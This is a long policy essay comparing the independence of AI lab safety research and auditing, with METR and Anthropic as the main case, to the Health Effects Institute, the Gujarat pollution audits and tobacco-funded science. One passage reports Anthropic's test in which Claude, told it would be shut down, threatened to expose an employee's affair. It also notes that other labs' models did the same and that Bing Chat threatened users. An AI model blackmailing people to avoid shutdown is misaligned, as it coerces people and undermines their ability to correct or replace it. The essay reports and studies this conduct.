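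Anthropic also withdrew one of METR's planned checks midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check concerned how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The result would have been unusually useful for judging whether Anthropic's safety research is more than a small addition to its main business. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withdraw the check, but a company has less need to redact findings if it can cancel the checks that would produce them.

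Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that relying on evaluators' private judgement creates a broader problem, because safety standards can't develop if the evidence stays hidden. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims that anyone can cleanly verify. A financial auditor can keep a client's records private because accountants broadly agree on how to interpret them. AI evaluators don't have comparable rules yet, so other researchers need to see their evidence to find mistakes.

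Gyges doubts that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic even with good access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. During the November assessment, one team member was discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer, which they declined. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

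These ties are a good reason to want several evaluators, but METR's record does not suggest that it goes easy on Anthropic. It criticised the February report, disputed the company's wording about the factor of two and disclosed the cancelled check. Gyges' point about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a supervisor has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It can afford to refuse a lab's money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but it still needs the lab's permission to do this work.

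## Changing who pays: the Health Effects Institute, pollution audits in Gujarat and AI safety funding

METR is unusual in refusing payment from the labs it assesses, since companies in most industries choose and pay their own auditors. Two attempts to change this are well documented. Carmakers and their regulator jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, an American research institute. In Gujarat, India, an experiment stopped factories from choosing who measured their pollution.

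### How the Health Effects Institute works

In the late 1970s, US carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted research on exhaust fumes that both could trust. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute in Boston and agreed to share the cost of its core work. The EPA contributed $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

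This is arm's-length funding, in which a body the company does not control hands out the company's money. The Health Effects Institute divides the main decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors, who must agree |
| Who sits on the scientific committees | The board, without the sponsors' approval |
| Which studies get money | A Research Committee, by competition |
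| Whether the results are sound | A separate Review Committee |
| Which results to publish | Nobody, because the institute publishes them all, with the Review Committee's commentary |

Like the Health Effects Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research had outside scientists rank applications, but the tobacco companies set its remit and could bypass the scientists by funding special projects. At the Health Effects Institute, carmakers share control of the board with their regulator, and neither side can block publication of an unwelcome result. Having a separate committee review the studies also helps, because scientists who chose a study may be slow to criticise it.

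### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute's best-known project was a check on someone else's research. In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published a study that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, was 26% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. The air in Steubenville contained 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre more fine particles, so each extra 10 micrograms went with a rise in the death rate of about

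1.26^(10 ÷ 18.6) − 1 ≈ 13%.

The EPA relied heavily on this study, and on a larger one that used American Cancer Society data, when it set the first national limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers had promised their participants confidentiality, so they gave the data to the Health Effects Institute instead. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to reanalyse both studies.

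Krewski's team first checked the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates and repeated the calculations. They found a programming error that had lost about 1% of the follow-up time in the Six Cities study. They estimated a 28% difference in death rates between Steubenville and Portage (95% confidence interval 10% to 48%).

They then tried other statistical models and added variables that the Harvard team had left out. The link between fine particles and deaths remained in most of these analyses, but it was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, deaths also rose with sulphur dioxide, so other pollutants may have caused some of the deaths attributed to fine particles.

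The report, published in 2000, confirmed a result that many industries disliked. Vehicle makers helped to fund the institute, so this is good evidence of its independence. The research also informed the EPA's decisions to lower its annual limit on fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic meter to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024, though by then the agency had many other studies to go on.

A reanalysis cannot fix a weakness in the original design. The study compared only six cities, and Steubenville and Portage differ in many ways besides their air. The reanalysis also did not satisfy everyone who wanted to see the data. In 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict its own use of studies whose data were not public, which could have excluded the Six Cities study. A court threw out the final version of that rule in 2021.

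### Criticisms of the institute and its position in 2026

Congress had doubts about the arrangement early on and asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to examine the institute's structure, the credibility and cost-effectiveness of its research, and whether it had reduced disputes between the two sides. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) counted 24 vehicle and engine makers among the funders. With that many, the institute can lose one angry company without much damage. The EPA provides its share alone, so a change of government is a greater risk to the institute than a dispute with one carmaker.

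Sponsors also gain some legitimacy. The institute runs a programme on the health effects of oil and gas production. Its funders include ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and the EPA, according to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*. The programme selects and reviews its research independently of them, under HEI Energy's version of the two-committee structure. ExxonMobil can still cite its support as evidence of good faith, whatever the studies find. This trade-off seems acceptable if the programme studies the questions that matter most to people who live near the wells.

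The Health Effects Institute published 17 major reports in 2025, and the EPA is helping to fund its plan for 2025 to 2030, according to a grant record on HigherGov. The greater threat is that the EPA, the institute's most important reader, may stop using the results. In January 2026 the agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution, as Feldscher reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (2026). By the decision-change criterion, even excellent research on air pollution is worth less if the regulator gives the harm less weight, though US states and other governments can still act on it.

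### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the water and air, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

The board considered the audit reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality, although the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. The board could fine or close a factory, or cut off its water and electricity. But a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, and the factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 on average. At that price, many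 auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the board's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
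| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges sampled at the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks. Near the end of the second year, they also remeasured pollution at some of the factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

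### What the new audits changed

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings compared with the colleges' | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 to 0.15 too low |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Actual pollution about six months after the last audit | – | 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the usual system |

Under the usual system, many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. A factory that claims to be slightly under the limit is less likely to attract attention than one that claims to emit no pollution or admits a violation.

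Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues got similar results when they compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firm tended to report more truthfully when someone else chose it, paid it and checked its work, so the new system did not work simply by selecting more honest auditors.

Pollution fell most at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the board kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The audits therefore reduced harm through a board that was able and willing to punish, and honest reports to a powerless board would probably have achieved much less.

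### Why the parts of the package cannot be separated

Every factory in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, and a small example with invented figures shows why. Suppose an auditor expects to earn 100,000 rupees from future work and would lose all of it if caught lying. With a 20% chance of a check, a false report costs the auditor

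0.20 × 100,000 = 20,000 rupees

on average, so the factory would have to offer a larger bribe than that. Without checks, a false report costs nothing however high the official fee is. Checks alone are weak too if the factory still chooses the auditor, because the promise of next year's contract can serve as the bribe. Random assignment at a fee below the cost of the work would just produce reports from auditors who had stayed at home.

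Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the second-year bonuses for accuracy helped on their own. Researchers would need more groups of factories, each with a different combination of rules, to find out whether the rest of the package would work without a given part, such as the central pool.

The pool for auditors' fees also came from research funds, so the experiment shows what happened when factories stopped paying auditors, but not whether they would accept a compulsory charge. It lasted two years and covered only small and medium-sized factories in one state, so the numbers will not carry over to other industries, even those with the same conflict of interest.

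### Who funds outside AI safety research

AI companies, and people who own shares in them, are behind much of the money for safety research outside the labs.

| Source | Example | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Company grants and fellowships | OpenAI's $10 million grant programme of December 2023; Anthropic's fellowships | The company |
| An industry fund | The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, over $10 million when announced in October 2023 | At first an outside administrator, later the Forum |
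| A government programme with company partners | The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, £15 million at its launch in July 2025 | The institute, with expert advisers |
| Philanthropy tied to lab wealth | Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic; the OpenAI Foundation, a large shareholder in OpenAI | The donor, or the donor's staff and advisers |

Company fellowships are the least independent. Anthropic researchers mentor its fellows, some of whom hope for a job there. This works well for training people and getting research done, but it is poorly suited to finding out things Anthropic would rather not know.

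Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its fund superficially resembles the tobacco companies' Council, since competitors jointly pay for research on a danger they share. But charities and individual donors also contributed, and the fund's first aim was to develop better tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Such research addresses the central question much more directly than most of what the Council funded.

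The Alignment Project is the closest AI equivalent to the Health Effects Institute. A government body runs it, Anthropic and Amazon were among its first partners, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. It funds research on how to make AI systems behave as intended, which the labs want to know anyway. It was not set up to study whether a sponsor's chatbot makes teenagers lonelier, so its sponsors risk less than the carmakers did when they funded the Health Effects Institute.

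It is harder to tell how independent wealthy donors are. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and has funded safety research for many years, so the company's success gives him more to give away. A grantee might hesitate to criticize a company that makes its donor richer. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called on labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months.

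Concern about technology companies funding research predates ChatGPT. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared these companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's and identified four aims: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions and events, to steer scientists' questions, and to find potentially useful academic allies. At least two large technology companies had been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, every year since 2015. All but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with a current or recent tie to such a company, and the exception had four heads of AI from big banks.

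These counts show that the companies were present throughout the field, but not that they changed its conclusions. Many machine-learning experts worked for them, so it would have been hard to organise a workshop without their employees. Abdalla and Abdalla's example of the Partnership on AI, which several technology companies founded in 2016, is more telling. Critics complained that its member civil-liberties groups and universities had no power, and that their membership served a "legitimating function".

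An AI institute modeled on the Health Effects Institute would need a government to fund about half of it, a board that both the government and the companies accept, and a rule that it publishes everything. A levy could raise enough money. At 0.1% of revenue, companies with combined revenue of $50 billion would pay $50 million a year, five times the total first promised for the Forum's fund.

Access would be harder to secure for AI research. Researchers can measure the air in Steubenville without asking a carmaker, but they need a company's permission to see how millions of people use its chatbot or to test an unreleased model. A lab that paid its levy but refused to hand over records would gain legitimacy while giving up little, so access would have to be a condition of the scheme or a legal duty.

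### A proposal for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a plan for auditors to check AI companies' safety claims using non-public information. The audits would cover whole companies, including security, management decisions and models used only internally. Some of the people who worked on the plan belong to METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and could gain from more demand for it.

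The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much an audit can establish. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at level 4 they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it for all developers of the most capable AI. The leading companies should soon reach level 2, where auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

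The levels would make it harder for a company to present a light check as a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change, because a company can alter a model within days of an audit.

Their safeguards for independence include compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and labs. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since an accounting reform in 2002.

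The evidence from Gujarat favours the last two ideas over disclosure. Everyone there already knew that the factories paid the auditors, yet the reports were still dishonest. A three-year limit on auditing the same factory did not prevent false reports either. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. The American reform of 2002 nearly included compulsory rotation of auditors, which three former heads of the financial regulator supported.

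A body that checks AI auditors could copy the engineering colleges in Gujarat by having a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. This would work well for a test with a clear score, such as how often a model gives instructions for making a weapon. It would work less well for a judgement such as METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, because two honest teams could disagree.

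Evaluators themselves have asked for some independence from labs. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, says that labs should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payments that depend on their findings. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should be independent, including financially. But it pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a large partnership to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients. Because of that partnership, Accenture would probably fail the letter's condition on other business.

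Even an auditor that met every condition in the letter could have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. Its fee may be fixed whatever it finds, but the lab still decides whether to invite it back the next year.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give the staff in charge of this enough power, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. The White House announced no way to enforce these promises. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

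The promise about staff matters because companies don't always act on internal warnings. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about the security of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

In December the six companies agreed that, by the end of 2026, each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

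The auditors don't have to finish any work by a set date, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. This is an example of the gap between means and ends. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also notes that the Accord does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like it, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

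The Accord changes incentives far less than the Gujarat reform did. Each lab chooses its own auditor, nobody repeats the auditor's tests, and no regulator has to act on the report. The Accord does bring in companies that had not announced anything like METR's access to Anthropic. If the audits are public, customers and legislators can at least compare them.

### What the law requires labs to publish

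California already requires some disclosure. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, large developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

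Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. This description serves a similar purpose to an evaluator's right to comment on redactions, except that the company writes it.

California's law lets the state enforce a company's voluntary framework. If a company makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a company that must follow its own framework has a reason to write a vaguer one, since a vague promise is harder to break. The law doesn't specify which tests a company must run or what score is too dangerous, and it doesn't require the company to hire an outside evaluator.

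The European Union's AI Act goes further in some respects. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Developers give most of the detail to the Commission's AI Office, so outsiders learn less, but the Act can still reduce risk because the regulator can demand changes. A New York law similar to California's is due to take effect in January 2027.

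Most drug trials have a public record of the planned study that anyone can compare with the published result. Neither California's law nor the European one provides such a record.

### Registering AI evaluations

Some researchers want AI developers to register studies in advance too. In 2020 a workshop at NeurIPS reviewed machine-learning experiments before anyone had run them. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al., 2023) proposes a standard form for recording how researchers will build and judge a model. A safety test's registration would name the model, the test, the methods for drawing out the model's full ability, the score that counts as dangerous and what the company will do if the model reaches that score.

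Flexibility in testing can hide a danger even if every number is true. Suppose a model is slightly over a threshold, and a single run of the test has a 25% chance of putting it under. If testers try five equally reasonable versions of the test and the results are independent, the chance that at least one puts the model under is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%.

A company that reports only the version it prefers out of five can usually clear the model, though less often if the results are related, as a drug trial's outcomes tend to be. If the company has registered one version or promised to report all five, readers can see what happened.

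Publicly registering each planned test would also let outsiders know that results should exist, which in Dye's model leaves companies less able to hide bad ones. Outsiders could see when a company cancels a check partway through, as Anthropic did with METR's look at its computing power, even if the evaluator had no right to mention it.

Publishing a test in advance could ruin it, because developers could train a model on the questions. It could also help attackers, because some tests contain information they could use. The company could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from the document. The code reveals nothing useful, but anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed the plan. The registry would have to require companies to reveal every plan eventually, at least to a regulator. Otherwise a company could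 register ten different thresholds and reveal only the one its model stayed below.

Another objection to registration is that testers often discover dangerous behaviour by following up something odd. OpenAI's testers thought the sycophantic GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and no registered plan would have included a check for that. Testers could still explore in this way under registration, but a lab could use registered results that show no problems to play down an unplanned finding. Companies would therefore also have to publish important unplanned findings and label them as unplanned.

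Enforcement is the main difficulty. Medical journals could insist on registration because drug companies needed them to reach doctors, but AI labs can publish results on their own websites. Governments have more leverage as customers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI systems, with stricter terms for uses such as health and defence. The same contracts could require labs to register their tests.

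## How to tell the two kinds of research apart

To judge whether a company's research reduces risk, outsiders have to rely on what they can see, such as papers, contracts and release dates. The cases from tobacco, oil, drugs, pollution audits, social media and AI suggest five questions. Relying on any one of them would lead to the wrong conclusion in at least one real case, so outsiders also need to know how much weight each answer deserves.

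### How much a finding should change an outsider's mind

Statisticians measure the weight of evidence with a likelihood ratio. Here, the ratio is how likely the evidence is if the company's safety research mostly reduces risk, divided by how likely it is if the research mostly serves legitimacy. The outsider multiplies their earlier odds that the research mostly reduces risk by this ratio to get the new odds.

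Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to do safety research mainly for legitimacy or mainly to reduce risk. The company then publishes a paper showing that its product passed a safety test. If 90% of each kind of company would publish such a paper, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1, so the outsider has learned nothing about which kind this company is.

An unfavourable finding about a product the company currently sells is more informative. If 60% of risk-reducing companies would publish one and only 20% of the others would, the odds become

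1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.20) = 3 to 1,

or a 75% chance that the company is risk-reducing. These percentages are illustrative, as are the others in the table. Nobody has measured them.

| What the outsider sees | Risk-reducing companies | Other companies | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is risk-reducing, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable paper | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| An unfavourable finding about a current product | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
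| No unfavourable finding | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% |
| An unfavourable finding, once companies know that outsiders reward them | 60% | 45% | 1.3 | 57% |

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who begins with odds of 1 to 9 against the company reaches only 1 to 3 after it publishes an unfavourable finding. A second such finding would triple the odds again only if it were independent of the first. It usually adds less, because a company of either kind is more likely to publish an unfavourable finding if it has already published one.

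### Could a bad result have come out?

The Health Effects Institute's sponsors can't stop it from publishing a study, whereas former Meta researchers say the company removed questions when it thought the answers were too risky to know. A favourable result from the institute is therefore much better evidence than one from Meta.

Asking only whether the company could have blocked a study gives too much credit to the Council for Tobacco Research. Its ordinary grantees were largely free to publish, but they mostly studied subjects unlikely to embarrass a cigarette maker. An outsider also has to ask whether the study could have produced damaging results.

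Some bad results are never written up. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who email a supervisor about a possible design fault, because the email could help the other side in a lawsuit. The paper also describes Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on their causes. Because users had seen the threats, outsiders at least knew that Microsoft had something to explain.

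### Did outsiders know of the study beforehand?

Turner and colleagues could identify the unpublished antidepressant trials because companies had registered them with the FDA. Without that record, a company that published everything would have looked the same as one that published only its successes.

The useful warning about the sycophantic GPT-4o update came from testers' unplanned impressions, so a reader who trusted only planned tests would have misjudged the update. Announcing a test in advance makes a favourable result more believable, but the lack of an announcement is a poor reason to dismiss an unfavourable one.

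### Does it concern the product now on sale?

Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested whether it gave dangerous help with weapons, whereas most of the Council's money went to basic biology. Only the first kind of research could directly show a company whether to change the product it was about to sell.

Outsiders should also check that the company tested the version it sells. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) mentions reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark and released a different one. That benchmark was not a safety test, but a company could do the same with a safety test.

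This test can mislead, as with Scale AI. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the company evaluated other developers' models, but the scorers found no evaluations of its own product. Evaluating other developers' models fails the test but may still reduce risk elsewhere, and so may basic research.

### Did a decision change at a cost?

Exxon's accurate climate forecasts do not seem to have reduced how much oil it sold. Anthropic, by contrast, added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, at some expense, after tests that were only inconclusive. Exxon would have looked better than Anthropic if the two companies had been judged by the quality of their science.

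The sacrifices a company makes for its safety research help to tell the two kinds apart, because a company that cares only about its image is less willing to make them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, and the AI labs have given examples of most of them.

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, such as Anthropic's former commitment to pause.
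- Sunk costs are costs that a company accepts from the start, such as building test facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, like the computing power that OpenAI's monitoring system uses for as long as it runs.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the company can recover them over time. CSET's examples include investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily.

Anthropic's commitment turned out to be weak evidence, because the company dropped it and the main consequence was that some outsiders trusted it less. Ongoing spending is better evidence, but only while the company continues it.

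The cost test is hard to apply to Mythos, the Anthropic model with strong hacking ability, because outsiders don't know how much revenue the company gave up by withholding it from general release or how much its reputation gained. Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model in April 2026. It gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before similar abilities spread, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute instead treated the announcement as part of a trend of marketing through "fear, uncertainty and doubt".

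The test also undervalues quick repairs. An engineer who fixes a serious fault in an afternoon may prevent more harm than a company that pauses training for two weeks.

### Can outsiders check the data?

In Gujarat, repeat measurements by engineering colleges exposed false readings that nobody could have identified by reading the auditors' reports more carefully.

Exxon does well on this test, because outsiders could check its published climate research and found it sound. Checking the data can show that a result is right, but not that anyone in the company used it.

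Outsiders can check little of what AI companies do internally. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop AI safety benchmarks, found that companies rely heavily on their own evaluations and rarely share them. Companies often update these tests using usage records and the results of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). Such tests may well be more realistic than public benchmarks, so outsiders who credit only what they can check may overlook some of the companies' most useful work. The study recommends that companies publish at least a general description of their methods, which would help a little.

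### When companies know the tests

A company that knows how outsiders will judge it can try to pass without doing the work. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability", and notes that the meaning of a signal can shift when people have an incentive to misuse it. For example, a company could look for a minor fault it already knows how to fix, publish it with an apology and announce the repair. It could then point to an unfavourable finding about a current product and a changed decision, while giving up almost nothing. If enough companies did this, the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 towards 1, as in the last row of the table.

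One of Anthropic's best-known tests shows how hard it is to judge a real finding. The company gave its model Claude control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails showed that the firm was about to shut Claude down and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. Anthropic said it then made changes and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail in a retest, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

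The finding was embarrassing, concerned Anthropic's own model and apparently led to a change. But Anthropic also reported that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies resorted to blackmail, so publication put it at little disadvantage. The account of the change also comes from Anthropic. There is no evidence that Anthropic staged anything, but the likelihood ratio for this case is probably well below 3.

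Findings are harder to stage when the company does not control their content or timing. For this reason, METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models deserves more weight, even though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Documents that a court forces a company to hand over also deserve more weight.

### Where AI differs from tobacco

Several of these tests draw on the tobacco industry's behaviour, so their value for AI depends partly on how similar the two industries are. According to Casper and colleagues, in past debates on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies facing regulation promoted biased science and insisted that there was not enough evidence to act. They worry that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" could have the same effect. They point out that a 2024 article making such a call did not list the company ties of five of its 17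 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 ways companies gain influence over regulation and public debate, based partly on research into tobacco, oil and drug companies. The list includes ethics-washing as well as more familiar methods such as lobbying. The researchers found 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles about AI.

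These counts depend heavily on who classified the articles and how the articles were chosen. Two people classified each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same items for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a researchers' discussion forum, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters. The study is good evidence that methods familiar from tobacco also occur in AI. As Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure how common these methods are or whether they changed any regulation.

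The comparison with cigarette makers fits worst where AI labs advertise the danger of their own technology. Fortune (2026) described an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house and then rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. No cigarette maker would have run a similar advertisement. Critics see such warnings as another way to sell the product. Emily Bender, a linguist, called them part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that a company that warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development will sound either hypocritical or manipulative.

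If the warnings are marketing, they have hurt Anthropic. According to Fortune, the advertisement mainly left viewers with the idea that all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing about a grim future. The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026) argued that Anthropic's advocacy led to government export controls on AI models, including its own. Some people also gave the same warnings before the labs existed, so the labs did not invent them to sell a product.

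Other parts of the industry behave more like tobacco companies. The most common argument in Birhane and colleagues' articles was that regulation stifles innovation, not that AI is dangerous. Kayser-Bril notes that in a 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction.

A cigarette maker had nothing to gain from a report that smoking causes cancer, but an AI lab might gain from a report that its model is very good at hacking, because customers want capable models. Outsiders should therefore give less weight to findings that a model is dangerously capable than to findings that it is faulty, for example that it flatters users or that its safeguards failed.

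Another difference is that some of AI's risks lie in the future. By 1964 the Surgeon General could cite years of studies of people who had died from smoking, but there are no deaths to study from an AI catastrophe that has not happened. When CBS News asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei about accusations of "safety theater", he said that people can verify some of the company's claims now, while others depend on the future. Casper and colleagues warn against taking comfort from a good record so far, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

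The lack of evidence also supports the strongest objection to the tobacco comparison, which is that people who ask for more evidence about AI may be right. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. Although the two sound alike, the doctor was speaking a year after the Surgeon General's report, while the evidence for some of the risks that the California bill addressed was thin. Honest sceptics and paid ones are about equally likely to ask for more evidence, so the request itself does little to tell them apart.

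Casper and colleagues accept part of this. They describe the supporters of evidence-based policy as a diverse group, and agree that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules on what companies may build. But they argue that limited understanding is also a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies register their models, assess the risks and report incidents. This is a good answer if someone checks the reports more carefully than Gujarat's pollution board checked those it received.

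The last big difference is that safety work can improve an AI product. Cigarette makers had no easy way to make smoking safe, but a model that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. AI labs therefore have a better commercial reason to do real safety research than tobacco companies had, which counts against dismissing all of it as public relations. But outsiders also learn less about a lab's priorities from such research, because a company interested only in revenue would do much of it anyway. Work on faults that customers enjoy, such as flattery, is more revealing because fixing them could drive users away.

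### How far experts agree about good safety research

Even an outsider with full access to a lab's research would have to judge its quality, and experts often disagree about that. To find out how well AI models can judge proposals for safety research, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, first needed human judgements that other experts would share.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Two pairs of researchers scored each proposal, first individually and then after discussing it with their partners. Baig and colleagues then checked how often researchers from different pairs agreed about which of two proposals was better.

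| Judgements included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All judgements before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, when the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs, with scores at least two points apart | 77% (estimated) |

Random guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated the 77% by combining scores from different people, because often no single researcher from the other pair had scored both proposals. When they used only the 50 pairs of proposals for which someone had scored both, agreement was 83%. The best AI model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time.

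Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two equally good judges each choose it with probability a, making their mistakes independently. The chance that they agree is

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 77% then means each judge is right about 87% of the time, while agreement of 53% means each is right about 62% of the time. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one expert's opinion would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.62 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.6. The ratio could be lower, because judges who share a mistaken assumption will agree without being right.

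Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, and these were easy to fix. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

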